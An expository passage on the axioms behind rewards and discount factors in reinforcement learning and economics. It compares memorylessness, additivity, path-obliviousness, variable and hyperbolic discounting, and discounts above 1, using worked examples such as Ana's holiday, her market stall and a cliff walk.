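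Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers such as "7" have meaning only through the preferences they refer to. The same is true of this utility of 7. It means, for example, that Ana should be indifferent between two days of hiking for certain, worth 6, and a fair coin toss between aba and ab, worth (7 + 5)/2 = 6.

She might not be. Suppose two days away are enough for her, and she values aba at 5, the same as ab. The coin toss is then worth only 5, and she chooses the two hikes. Her answers about shorter holidays can stay the same. Those answers already fix the rewards and discount factors, apart from the scale, so no other choice of numbers could fit her preferences. Her preferences still satisfy the first four axioms, because they come from a utility function, but they violate the fifth.

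### The algorithm and its cost

The procedure we used on Ana is, in essence, Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for constructing the reward and discount functions:

1. List the empty history, each single transition t and each repeated transition tt.
2. Sort the list from worst to best.
3. For each history, search for the gamble between the worst and the best that is equally good.
4. Convert the break-even probabilities into utilities, with the empty history at 0.
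5. Set r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1.

The last formula comes from applying the theorem to a repeated transition. Since u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(t) and r(t) = u(t), we have u(tt) = u(t) · (1 + γ(t)).

With k transitions, the list has 2k + 1 histories. Sorting them takes a number of comparisons proportional to k log k, and the total number of questions grows at the same rate if we fix the precision of the break-even probabilities. If each question in a search halves the range of possible probabilities, seven questions narrow it to less than one hundredth. The fern has nine histories, seven of them between the worst and the best, so the searches take 49 questions in addition to those for sorting.

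However, the number of transitions can itself be enormous. A black-and-white camera with 8 × 8 pixels can produce 2⁶⁴ different images, more than ten billion billion, so nobody could list even the single transitions. The algorithm is efficient when there are few observations and actions. For a robot with a camera, one would have to assume that similar images have similar rewards, which does not follow from the axioms or the theorem.

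The algorithm also relies on the five axioms. None of its questions cover three days in a row, so it would return the same numbers whether or not Ana tires of holidays after two days. Distinguishing these cases would require extra questions like the one about aba.

#### Transitions worth nothing by themselves

Step 5 divides by u(t), so it fails when u(t) = 0, meaning that the transition by itself is as good as the empty history. Suppose Ana's holiday can also include a rest day z, with r(z) = 0. Then u(zz) = 0 whatever γ(z) is, so we can't determine γ(z) by repeating the rest day. Such transitions are common. For example, AlphaZero gets a reward of 0 for every move but the last, so the formula would fail for almost every transition in its games.

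The solution is to follow the transition with something that does have a value. For any continuation s with u(s) ≠ 0, the theorem gives

γ(t) = (u(t · s) − u(t)) / u(s).

We can find γ(z) for the rest day by following it with a hike. If Ana's answers give u(za) = 4, the rest day leaves the value of the hike unchanged and γ(z) = 1. If they give u(za) = 2, then γ(z) = ½. Bowling and colleagues' formula is the special case where s = t.

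A suitable single transition s exists unless Ana is indifferent between all histories, in which case any discount function works. Using the same s for every t also keeps the list at 2k + 1 histories, because each t · s replaces a tt.

This version is also less sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the true utilities of t and tt are 0.02 and 0.03, so that γ(t) = ½. If we measure u(t) as 0.025, the original formula gives γ(t) = 0.03/0.025 − 1 = 0.2. With a continuation s worth 1, u(t · s) is 0.52, and the same error gives γ(t) = 0.52 − 0.025 = 0.495.

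#### Errors in the pseudocode

The pseudocode in the conference proceedings has some errors, which don't affect the theorem. It applies the discount factor formula to the empty history, where the formula gives 0/0. The empty history isn't a transition and needs no discount factor, so the pseudocode can skip it.

The search for break-even probabilities goes in the wrong direction. It compares a history with a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability p and the best otherwise. The search starts at p = 1, where the gamble always gives the worst outcome, so any better history beats it and p should go down. The printed rule instead raises p to 3/2, which is not a probability. Swapping the two updates doesn't fully fix the search, because each step still changes p by half its current value, so the steps need not shrink near the answer. An ordinary bisection, which keeps a lower and an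 upper limit and tries the midpoint, works and fits the paper's description of a "binary line search".

The sorting routine may also never finish. It splits a list by comparing every item with one chosen item, then calls itself on the two parts. If the chosen item is the worst in the list, one part is empty and the other is the whole list again. Any standard sorting method avoids this.

### When the goal belongs to a designer

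So far the goal has been subjective, meaning that the agent itself experiences the transitions that determine the reward. The theorem carries over almost unchanged to an objective goal, such as Ana's goal for her watering robot. If her preferences over histories of her own observations satisfy the five axioms, the theorem gives a reward and a discount factor for each of those observations. If she observes both the robot's actions and the full state of the world, the reward and discount are functions of the state and the action, as in an ordinary MDP. The robot senses only the soil, so it could not compute a reward that depended on yellow leaves, and Ana has to send it the reward.

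Ana could send the agent the reward and the discount factor as separate numbers, or she could multiply each reward by the earlier discount factors and send only the result. Bowling and colleagues choose the second option because it keeps the standard arrangement, in which the agent receives one number at each step, but they concede that the first is a plausible alternative.

Suppose a program plans the days of Ana's holiday and she sends it the rewards. For aba, the undiscounted rewards are 4, 2 and 4. With the discounts already applied, she would send 4, 1 and 2. Each of these numbers is the change in utility when a day is added at the end, as the utility goes from 0 to 4, then to 5, then to 7. They are the telescoping rewards that the first four axioms alone provide, and they depend on the past, so the first hike earns 4 and the second earns 2.

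Under the fifth axiom, the reward still depends on the past, but only through a single number, the product of the discount factors so far. Ana can update this product each day without remembering anything else. The program can't predict the reward for a hike without the product. If its learning algorithm relies on Markov rewards, it is therefore better to send the reward and discount separately, or to include the product in the program's state.

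Ana's observations also limit the goals she can have. If she sees only the leaves, two histories with the same leaf colours are the same history to her, even if the robot used ten times as much water in one of them. Even if her preferences satisfy all five axioms, the resulting reward cannot penalise wasted water unless she observes the water meter.

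## Weaker and stronger axioms about time

Temporal γ-indifference requires that a first transition scale all later differences in utility by one factor, and that this factor lie between 0 and 1. A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had proposed three axioms stated without a factor, each stricter than the one before. Memorylessness allows any positive factor, additivity fixes the factor at 1, and path-obliviousness makes everything between the start and the end of a history irrelevant.

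### Memorylessness

The axiom says that a shared past never changes the ranking of what follows. For every history h and all lotteries A and B that can follow it,

h · A ≽ h · B exactly when A ≽ B.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's histories run through the states of one Markovian world, so A and B must start in the state where h ends. They argue that because the present state of such a world contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. The conclusion doesn't follow. The state of Ana's kitchen may determine how likely the coffee machine is to work, but if she wants exactly one coffee, whether she prefers a future with another coffee still depends on how many she has had.

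The axiom concerns only rankings, yet it leads to a formula with numbers. A preference relation satisfies the first four axioms and memorylessness if and only if

u(t · h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h), with u(ε) = 0 and m(t) > 0,

for some reward r(t) and some multiplier m(t). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a Markovian world with these two functions an affine-reward MDP. Pitis had reached an equivalent formula in 2019 from a longer list of axioms.

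The formula comes from comparing u(h), the utility of a continuation h by itself, with u(t · h), its utility after a fixed transition t. By memorylessness, both utilities rank all lotteries over continuations in the same way. Two utility functions that do so are positive affine transformations of each other, so u(t · h) is a constant plus a positive multiple of u(h). Calling the constant r(t) and the multiplier m(t) gives the formula.

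The two scores must be related in this way because of calibration. Ana's break-even probability for Prompt was 0.8, and both scores describe the same choices, so Prompt must be 80% of the way from Worst to Best on both. If Worst and Best have utilities 0 and 1 by themselves, and 3 and 3.5 after t, then Prompt has utility 0.8 by itself and 3.4 after t. The same reasoning applies to every other history h, so the second score is always 3 + ½ · u(h).

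Bowling and colleagues prove this using the best and the worst of all histories. These may not exist, because histories can be arbitrarily long and their utilities can grow without limit. We can instead use any two histories that Ana doesn't consider equally good. If a third history is better than both or worse than both, we calibrate whichever of the three is in the middle.

The argument needs gambles because two sets of scores can put histories in the same order without one being a shift and stretch of the other. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 1, 4 and 9 are an example. The argument also assumes that a coin tossed before t and a coin tossed after t give the same lottery, which the definition of t · A guarantees.

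If an agent's preferences are memoryless, its best action depends only on the current state, because multiplying the utilities of all continuations by the same positive number doesn't change which is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some optimal policy uses only the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value when it runs for ever.

### A goal that needs the multiplier

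Suppose Ana runs a market stall. On a good day she earns 1 (in hundreds of euros), and on a bad day she loses 1. She cares only about her total G at the end of the season, but she dislikes risk, and her utility is

u = 1 − exp(−kG)

for some positive k. Economists call this exponential utility. With k = ln 2 it becomes 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, so totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have utilities 0, ½, ¾ and ⅞. Each extra hundred euros adds half as much as the previous one.

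We can split off a first day that earns r and call the total of the later days G:

1 − exp(−k(r + G)) = (1 − exp(−kr)) + exp(−kr) · (1 − exp(−kG)).

This is the memoryless formula, with a reward of 1 − exp(−kr) and a multiplier of exp(−kr) for the first day. With k = ln 2, a good day has reward ½ and multiplier ½, and a bad day has reward 1 − 2 = −1 and multiplier 2. A bad day followed by a good one therefore has utility −1 + 2 · ½ = 0, as it should for a total of 0.

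A loss makes Ana poorer, and each euro matters more to her when she is poor, so everything after the loss counts double. The multiplier here doesn't reflect impatience, since she doesn't care whether the good day comes first or second.

Her choices between gambles don't depend on how much she has earned. At the start of the season, she prefers a certain 1 to a coin toss between 0 and 2, because their expected utilities are ½ and ⅜. After she has earned 3, the expected utilities are 60/64 and 59/64, so she still prefers the certain 1. The difference has shrunk from ⅛ to 1/64 because the three good days have a combined multiplier of ⅛.

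Many other utility functions for money lack this property. If Ana's utility were √G, she would at first be indifferent between getting 1 for sure and a coin toss between 0 and 4. After earning 5, she would prefer the coin toss, because the average of √5 and √9 is greater than √6. No reward and multiplier for single days could represent that goal.

Exponential utility satisfies memorylessness, but it violates the fifth axiom if a day can bring a loss, because the multiplier then exceeds 1. Rescaling u doesn't change the multipliers. Ten bad days in a row have a combined multiplier of 1,024. If the stall never loses money, all multipliers are at most 1 and the goal satisfies both axioms.

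### Additivity

Memorylessness stops the past from changing how Ana ranks futures, but what happens later can still change which earlier events she prefers. On her holiday, a hike had reward 4 and multiplier ½, while a boat trip had reward 2 and multiplier 1. The hike is better by itself. But if five boat trips follow, with a total reward of 10, starting with the hike gives 4 + ½ · 10 = 9 and starting with a boat trip gives 2 + 10 = 12. The holiday with the better first part is therefore worse overall, even though the rest is the same.

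The additivity axiom rules this out. For all pasts g and h, all lotteries A and B that can follow both, all lotteries C and D, and every probability p,

p(g · A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(g · B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when

p(h · A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h · B) + (1 − p)D.

If C and D are the same lottery, we can remove them by independence. Taking h to be the empty history then gives memorylessness. Additivity is stronger because C and D may differ. Ana then has to weigh the improvement from B to A against the change from C to D, and her answer depends on how large the improvement is. Additivity therefore requires that a different past not change the size of the improvement.

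The proof that the multiplier is 1 starts from a lottery that is trivially as good as itself:

½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h.

By additivity, we can put a transition t in front of the first history on each side:

½(t · h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h.

Applying the memoryless formula to t · h and multiplying by 2 gives r(t) + m(t) · u(h) = r(t) + u(h). If some continuation h of t has nonzero utility, then m(t) = 1. If none does, m(t) has no effect and we can set it to 1. The utility of a history is then the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

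Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. In an appendix, they show that memorylessness and a simpler condition, which they trace to Meyer (1976), can together replace additivity. For any two pasts g and h and any two continuations x and y, the simpler condition requires Ana to be indifferent between a coin toss that gives g · x or h · y and one that gives g · y or h · x. Each past and each continuation has a probability of ½ in both tosses, so only the pairing differs.

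Ana's goal for her market stall fails this test. Let g and x be good days, and h and y bad ones. The first coin toss gives two good days or two bad ones, with expected utility (¾ − 3)/2 = −9/8. The second gives one good day and one bad day in either order, with utility 0. Ana prefers the second because the good day makes up for the bad one. A goal with a constant discount factor passes the test when g and h have the same length, because both then discount what follows equally. It fails when only one of g and h is empty.

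So additivity rules out discounting in the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead put discounting in the environment, by multiplying the probability that the interaction continues after each step by a constant discount factor γ. A reward ten steps away then counts for less because the agent may never reach it. This method can't reproduce a multiplier of 2, because no probability is greater than 1.

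With additivity, we also need to ask Ana less. Suppose she can judge only complete journeys from her home, and we want the utility of a section that starts at a mountain hut. We take the utility of the journey to the hut followed by the section, and subtract the utility of the journey to the hut. Under memorylessness alone, this subtraction gives the section's utility times the multiplier of the journey to the hut. If we don't know that multiplier, we can't compare the section with journeys that start somewhere else.

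### Path-obliviousness

For some goals, only the final result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. Freestyle swimming fits only if the state includes the elapsed time, since the swimmer wants to arrive first.

Path-obliviousness is like additivity, but it lets us replace the whole journey, including its starting point. Suppose A and B start in one state, while A′ and B′ start in another. If A′ has the same probabilities of final states as A, and B′ has the same as B, then

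pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)D

exactly when

pA′ + (1 − p)C ≽ pB′ + (1 − p)D.

It follows that any two histories with the same start and end are equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that we could also assume this as an axiom alongside additivity.

The resulting utility depends on a potential φ, a number for each state. For a history that starts in s and ends in s′,

u = φ(s′) − φ(s).

The proof assumes that some state s₀ leads to all others. We give s₀ any potential φ(s₀). For every other state s, we set φ(s) to φ(s₀) plus the utility of a path from s₀ to s. The choice of path doesn't matter, because all paths between the same two states are equally good. If a path goes from s₀ to s and then to s′, the rewards add up, so the part from s to s′ must have utility φ(s′) − φ(s).

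Altitude is a potential of this kind. Suppose Ana cares only about how many metres she gains, and that the valley is at 600 metres, a hut at 1,400 and the summit at 2,200. Walking from the valley to the hut and then to the summit gives her 800 + 800 = 1,600, and so does taking a cable car directly from the valley to the summit. Walking up and back down gives her 0. Measuring altitude from a different reference level shifts all three altitudes by the same amount, so her gains stay the same.

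Each stricter axiom leaves fewer numbers to specify. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has up to 10 · 2 · 10 = 200 transitions. An affine-reward MDP needs up to 400 numbers, an additive reward up to 200, and a potential only 10.

### Comparison with the fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues claim that their axiom generalises memorylessness and additivity. They prove one theorem for each, and the first needs a correction.

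According to Theorem 6.1, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom if the discount function can take any value from 0 upwards, rather than only values between 0 and 1. The wider range is necessary, as the bad days at Ana's stall show. But the theorem is false when the discount factor of t is 0, because the fifth axiom can then hold while memorylessness fails. The fifth axiom makes Ana indifferent between all continuations of t, whereas memorylessness requires her to prefer t · A to t · B whenever she prefers A to B.

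The printed proof excludes this case by assuming that γ(t) is positive, and the theorem is correct with that restriction. We could instead allow γ(t) = 0 and weaken memorylessness to a one-way condition: if A ≽ B, then t · A ≽ t · B. Ana may then become indifferent after t, but her ranking cannot reverse. The calibration argument still gives a constant plus a multiple of u(h), but the multiple may now be 0.

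The case matters because Bowling and colleagues use discount factors of 0 to separate episodes, such as one game from the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh don't need a discount factor of 0 to do this, because their environment can terminate. A discount factor of 0 also does no harm to an agent without memory, because when the agent is indifferent between all futures, every action is equally good.

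By Theorem 6.2, the fifth axiom with γ(t) = 1 for every transition is equivalent to additivity. The theorem is true, but the printed proof of one direction is incomplete. It derives memorylessness from additivity and then cites Theorem 6.1, which gives some discount factor but doesn't show that it equals 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's argument with the two coin tosses supplies the missing step.

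| Axiom added to the first four | Utility | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) · u(h) | any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) | from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 1 |

As originally stated, neither memorylessness nor temporal γ-indifference implies the other, because memorylessness allows a factor of 2 but not 0, while temporal γ-indifference allows 0 but not 2.

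### Stationarity in economics

Economists had an axiom much like memorylessness by 1960, but for choices without chance. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied consumption programs that run for ever, with one level of consumption in each period. His postulate of stationarity, in the form that Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give it, says that for all programs x and y and every first consumption c,

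(c, x) ≽ (c, y) exactly when x ≽ y.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates this with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Without gambles, stationarity is much weaker than memorylessness. It implies that the utility of (c, x) increases with the utility of x, but not that the increase is linear. At Ana's stall, 1 − 2⁻ᴳ ranks guaranteed totals exactly as G does, so stationarity doesn't distinguish an Ana who dislikes risk from one who simply adds up her earnings.

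A discounted sum therefore requires another axiom. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that Ana's ranking of what happens in the first two periods does not depend on what happens later. Together with stationarity and some technical conditions, this gives a discounted sum with a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. They also repair two flaws in Koopmans's analysis. He never said which programs people had to be able to rank, and his axioms unintentionally implied that utility is bounded.

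Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended these ideas to lotteries over endless programs. Two of his assumptions together amount to memorylessness, and he obtained the affine formula almost forty years before Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh:

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) · U(y).

Epstein's multiplier B(c) is always below 1, which he took as support for the common view that uncertainty makes people discount the future. But uncertainty can't be enough by itself, because Ana's stall also involves lotteries and a bad day there has a multiplier of 2. One difference between the two cases is that Ana's season ends, while Epstein's programs go on forever.

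Epstein's setting rules out exponential utility. If a stall earned at least some fixed amount every day forever, every total would be infinite and every utility would be 1, so Ana would be indifferent between all programs. The setting does allow other multipliers that fall as consumption rises, and Epstein shows that they express an aversion to correlation between periods, like Ana's dislike of pairing good days with good and bad with bad. To get a constant discount factor, he must also assume that later consumption never changes how people rank lotteries over the first two periods.

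### When Ana learns the result

All the formulas so far assume that it doesn't matter when Ana learns how a gamble turned out. David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped this assumption in 1978. Their 1979 sequel, *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, describes their criterion as a generalisation of expected utility that takes account of preferences about when uncertainty is resolved.

In *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) write the value of a situation as U(c, x), where c is consumption now and x is the expected value of the next period's situation. U rises with x, but not necessarily linearly.

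Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana goes hiking on Wednesday, which is worth 1, or stays at home, which is worth 0. Nothing happens on Tuesday, and she can't use the result to plan anything. Let U(c, x) = c + x². If she doesn't know the result on Tuesday, then x = ½ and Tuesday's value is ¼. If she learns it on Tuesday morning, Tuesday's value is 1 or 0, with an average of ½. On Monday, she would therefore prefer to find out early. With √x instead of x², she would prefer to wait, because Tuesday's value is then √½, or about 0.71, compared with an average of ½ if she finds out early. With ½x, both arrangements are worth ¼ and she has no preference.

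Kubler and colleagues point out that the recursion reduces to expected utility when U is linear in x. They also report a result in the other direction, by Kreps and Porteus, that someone who never cares when uncertainty is resolved must have preferences that fit expected utility. The proof for memorylessness relied on the same indifference when it assumed that it doesn't matter whether a coin is tossed before or after t. Without that assumption, t could change the scale of utilities nonlinearly as well as shift and stretch it.

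The theories of Bowling and colleagues and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out a preference about timing through their choice of outcomes, not through an axiom. A history records what happened, so both arrangements give Ana the same lottery, a quiet Tuesday followed by an even chance of a hike. But people often care about timing. In an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer that Kubler and colleagues cite, only about 40% of participants were indifferent to it.

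Adding the news to the history, for example as a phone call on Tuesday, can't reproduce Ana's preferences in general, although it lets her give a higher utility to histories with an early call. If the chance of a hike is p and nobody calls, Tuesday's value is p², whereas the expected utility of the two possible histories is linear in p. This is because the histories include whether she went hiking, but not how likely it was beforehand.

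## What discounting the axioms allow, and how endless histories are compared

So far, we have assigned utilities only to histories that end, but many reinforcement learning tasks have no last step. In 2019, Pitis extended the theory to these tasks by ranking endless futures directly. Bowling and colleagues instead rank only finite histories, and compare two policies on an endless task by their first n steps, for larger and larger n. The choice of method affects which discount factors are possible and whether Ana can compare any two policies.

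### Preferences over a state and a policy

The outcomes in Pitis's theory are prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, such as "the soil is dry, and Ana waters whenever it is dry". It represents everything that might happen from then on, with the probabilities. Pitis rejected the simpler choice of histories because a history shows only what happened, so it omits what the agent would have done in a dangerous place that it risked entering but didn't. He also rejected the simpler choice of policies without a starting state, because which of two policies is better may depend on where the agent starts.

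Pitis assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on anything that happened earlier. The one-coffee goal meets this condition only if the state includes the counter. The ranking must also cover prospects with different starting states, although an agent already in one state never has to choose between them. To make sense of such comparisons, he imagines a designer who doesn't yet know which state the agent will start in. He concedes that it is hard to find out anyone's preferences over prospects.

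He applies the four axioms of expected utility to lotteries over prospects and adds three more.

1. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** If two policies lead to the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there. If Ana's fern can't catch fire, it makes no difference what she would do if it did.
2. **Dynamic consistency.** Suppose the agent is about to take an action and has two plans for what to do afterwards. It ranks the plans the same way before the action as after it, when it does not yet know the next state.
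3. **Horizon continuity.** Suppose the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility approaches that of following the first policy forever.

Bowling and colleagues don't need an axiom like the first, because they compare policies only by their lotteries over histories. The third axiom excludes some goals that only an endless history can satisfy. Suppose Ana assigns a utility of 1 to practising the piano every day forever and 0 to everything else. Practising for n days and then stopping has utility 0 for every n, so the utilities don't approach 1 as n grows.

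Dynamic consistency has the same role as memorylessness and leads to a formula of the same kind. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy Π, the utility is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the expected value over the possible next states. The discount Γ(s, a) may be different for each state and action. It must be positive, and horizon continuity limits how large it can be in the long run.

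Practitioners already used variable discounts. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) introduced a discount that depends on the transition, so that one formalism covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue.

Pitis presents his result as justifying a slight generalisation of White's formalism, since he also allows discounts above 1. But his formula is narrower in that the discount can't depend on which next state occurs. Such dependence can violate dynamic consistency. Suppose Ana sets out on a trip, with equal chances of sun and rain, and the discount is 1 if it is sunny and 0 if it rains. One plan has utility 1 in sun and 0 in rain, and another has 0 in sun and 2 in rain. Before she leaves, the expected discounted utilities are ½ and 0, so she prefers the first plan. Once she has left but hasn't yet seen the weather, the expected utilities are ½ and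 1, so she prefers the second.

### The cliff

Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show that a constant discount can't express every goal that satisfies his axioms. Ana walks forever along three parallel paths at different heights. At each step, she can stay on her path or jump down one level, but she can't climb up. Staying on the low path forever has utility 100. The other utilities are as follows, where "go down" means jumping down one level per step until she reaches the low path.

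| | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 50 | 0 |
| Go down at once | 70 | 80 |
| Stay for one step, then go down | 60 | 70 |

Let us try a constant discount of 0.9 and work out the rewards from the routes that go down. Staying on the high path for one step must satisfy 60 = r + 0.9 · 70, so its reward is −3. For the middle path, 70 = r + 0.9 · 80, so the reward is −2. Staying forever repeats the same reward at every step, which gives

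high path: −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30,  middle path: −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20.

The correct values are 50 and 0. The numbers are wrong, and so is the order.

No other constant discount γ does better. If γ is constant, waiting one step before going down costs (1 − γ) times the gap between going down at once and staying forever. The wait costs 10 on both paths, so the two gaps must be equal:

70 − u(stay high) = 80 − u(stay middle).

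Staying on the middle path would therefore always be worth 10 more than staying on the high path. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change which of the two is better.

With variable discounts, everything fits. On the high path, waiting one step reduces the gap from 20 to 10, so the discount is ½. On the middle path it reduces the gap from 80 to 70, so the discount is ⅞. The rewards for staying are then 25 and 0:

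- High path: 25 + ½ · 50 = 50 and 25 + ½ · 70 = 60.
- Middle path: 0 + ⅞ · 0 = 0 and 0 + ⅞ · 80 = 70.

The other three steps can keep a discount of 0.9, with rewards of −2 for jumping from high to middle, −10 for jumping from middle to low, and 10 for staying low. Anyone who believes rational agents must have a constant discount would have to explain what is irrational about Ana's utilities for these walks.

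### A constant discount that is right only about the best policy

A constant discount can still lead to the best behaviour. Let U\*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from state s, and U\*(s, a) the utility of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. For any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[U\*(s′)].

Adding γ · E[U\*(s′)] to both sides shows that the reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state equals U\*(s, a). The resulting MDP has the same optimal policy as the original goal and gives that policy the right value in every state. Pitis calls this MDP the "optimizing MDP" and proves that there is only one for each γ.

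In the cliff example, the optimal policy is to go down at once, and the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9 is the one we have just fitted. It gives the correct values for going down at once, 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path. Its values for staying on either path are wrong, but an optimal agent would never stay.

The error matters if the agent doesn't find the optimal policy. Suppose a robot on the high path hasn't discovered that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. It considers only staying where it is or jumping to the middle path and staying there. With Pitis's variable discounts, staying is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 · 0 = −2, so the robot should stay. In the optimizing MDP, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 · (−20) = −20, so it jumps.

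Pitis also derives a formula for the error. If a policy stays in one state and the discount there is Γ, then

true loss = (1 − γ) / (1 − Γ) · loss in the optimizing MDP,

where the loss is the difference from the optimal policy. Staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both lose 100 in the optimizing MDP. The factor is 0.1/0.5 = 1/5 for the high path and 0.1/0.125 = 4/5 for the middle path, so the true losses are 20 and 80. A policy with no loss in the optimizing MDP has no true loss either. But when two policies both fall short, the one with the smaller loss in the MDP may have the larger true loss.

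### Discount factors above 1

At Ana's market stall, a bad day doubled the importance of everything after it. Meyer and Epstein derived formulas like Pitis's, but each concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. Their argument, which Pitis reconstructs, relies on repetition. We can put it in a slightly simpler form:

1. Suppose a transition has a factor of 2, and take two futures whose utilities differ by 1.
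2. Put the transition in front of both futures. Their utilities now differ by 2.
3. Repeat this. The difference grows to 4, then 8, and after ten repetitions it is 1,024.
4. If all utilities lie between two fixed limits, the difference can't grow forever. The factor must therefore be at most 1.

The argument assumes that utilities are bounded and that the agent has preferences about any number of repetitions. The market stall's utilities are unbounded, because n bad days in a row have utility 1 − 2ⁿ, but this causes no difficulty as long as every season ends. The argument therefore doesn't explain why Bowling and colleagues limit discount factors to the range from 0 to 1. They follow White in treating that range as part of what "cumulative sum of rewards" means.

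Pitis questions the second assumption. A chess program need not have preferences about a game in which it plays e4 on every move, because the rules don't allow such a game. If a transition can't repeat indefinitely, the difference in step 3 need not grow without limit.

His example is a slippery version of the cliff. Whenever the walker tries to stay on the high path, there is a 50% chance of sliding down to the middle path. The reward for trying is 25 as before, but the discount is now 1.2. A walker who keeps trying, and goes down to the low path after a slide, has a utility U that satisfies

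U = 25 + 1.2 · (½ · U + ½ · 80) = 73 + 0.6 · U,

so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because each further step on the high path is 1.2 times as important but only half as likely, so its contribution falls by a factor of 0.6. A walker who never slipped would collect an infinite discounted sum, but the probability of never slipping is 0.

The permissible discounts therefore depend on the environment. If someone repaired the high path so that the walker never slipped, the utility of staying would grow without limit and violate horizon continuity. A discount of 1.2 is possible on the path only if the chance of remaining on it is below 5/6 at each step. Bowling and colleagues can't use Pitis's reply, because they also require preferences about impossible histories. But their histories are finite, so a discount of 1.2 would still give each one a finite utility.

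### What a constant discount requires

The fifth axiom allows each transition to have its own discount factor. To make the factor constant, we can add the simpler condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh trace to Meyer, but apply it only when both pasts are single transitions. For any transitions s and t and any lotteries A and B, it then requires

½(s · A) + ½(t · B) ~ ½(s · B) + ½(t · A).

Replacing each side by its expected utility and cancelling the rewards leaves

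(γ(s) − γ(t)) · (u(A) − u(B)) = 0.

Since this must hold even when A is better than B, the two discount factors must be equal.

Ana's holiday fails the test because a hike has a factor of ½ and a boat trip a factor of 1. A coin toss between a holiday of two hikes and one of two boat trips has an expected utility of (6 + 4)/2 = 5. If the toss instead decides whether a hike or a boat trip comes first, the expected utility is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. She prefers the mixed holidays because a hike reduces the value of a later hike more than that of a later boat trip.

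The condition is also hard to justify when transitions take different amounts of time. If Ana discounts by 0.9 per day, a two-day hike should have a factor of 0.81 and a one-day boat trip a factor of 0.9. A constant factor per transition would discount both trips equally, even though the hike takes a day longer.

Small errors in the discount factor can change values substantially. Pitis points out that raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless income by more than 10%, from 100 to about 111 for an income of 1 per step. He knew of no direct argument from axioms for the constant-discount MDP as a general model of rationality. Research on alternatives to constant discounting continues. *AdaGamma* (2026) covers discounts that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with attitudes to risk.

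### Hyperbolic discounting

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use this finding from psychology to introduce the problem of changing plans in *Time Consistent Discounting*. A constant discount can't explain this reversal, because an extra day always multiplies the value by the same factor.

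Hyperbolic discounting can. A reward that is d days away gets the weight

D(d) = 1 / (1 + κd),

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.2, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7. From 30 days earlier, the values are 100/7 ≈ 14.3 and 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3, so the larger amount wins.

Whether rewards and discounts can express hyperbolic preferences depends on when Ana applies the weights. Suppose she applies them once, on day 0, and keeps to the resulting ranking. We can then add the day number to the state, like the counter for coffees, and use the discount factor

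D(i + 1) / D(i)

on day i. Multiplying the factors for the first n days gives D(n)/D(0), because all the weights in between cancel. Since D(0) = 1, this is the weight she wanted. The method works for any positive weights, and the factors stay between 0 and 1 if the weights never increase.

For κ = 0.2, the factors are 5/6 on day 0 and 6/7 on day 1, rising to 35/36 on day 30. On day 30, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 · 35/36 ≈ 106.9, so Ana waits for it, as she planned. She becomes more patient every day without changing her plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) also describes a discount that makes an agent look further ahead over time while still keeping to its plans.

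Suppose instead that Ana restarts her discounting every morning, giving that day the weight 1. On day 0 she ranks $110 on day 31 above $100 on day 30, and on day 30 she reverses the ranking. No single preference relation can include both rankings, because they concern the same two histories. Adding the day number to the state therefore doesn't help. We could choose rewards that make her take the $100 on day 30, but then on day 0 she would already have preferred the $100.

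#### Which weights avoid a change of plan

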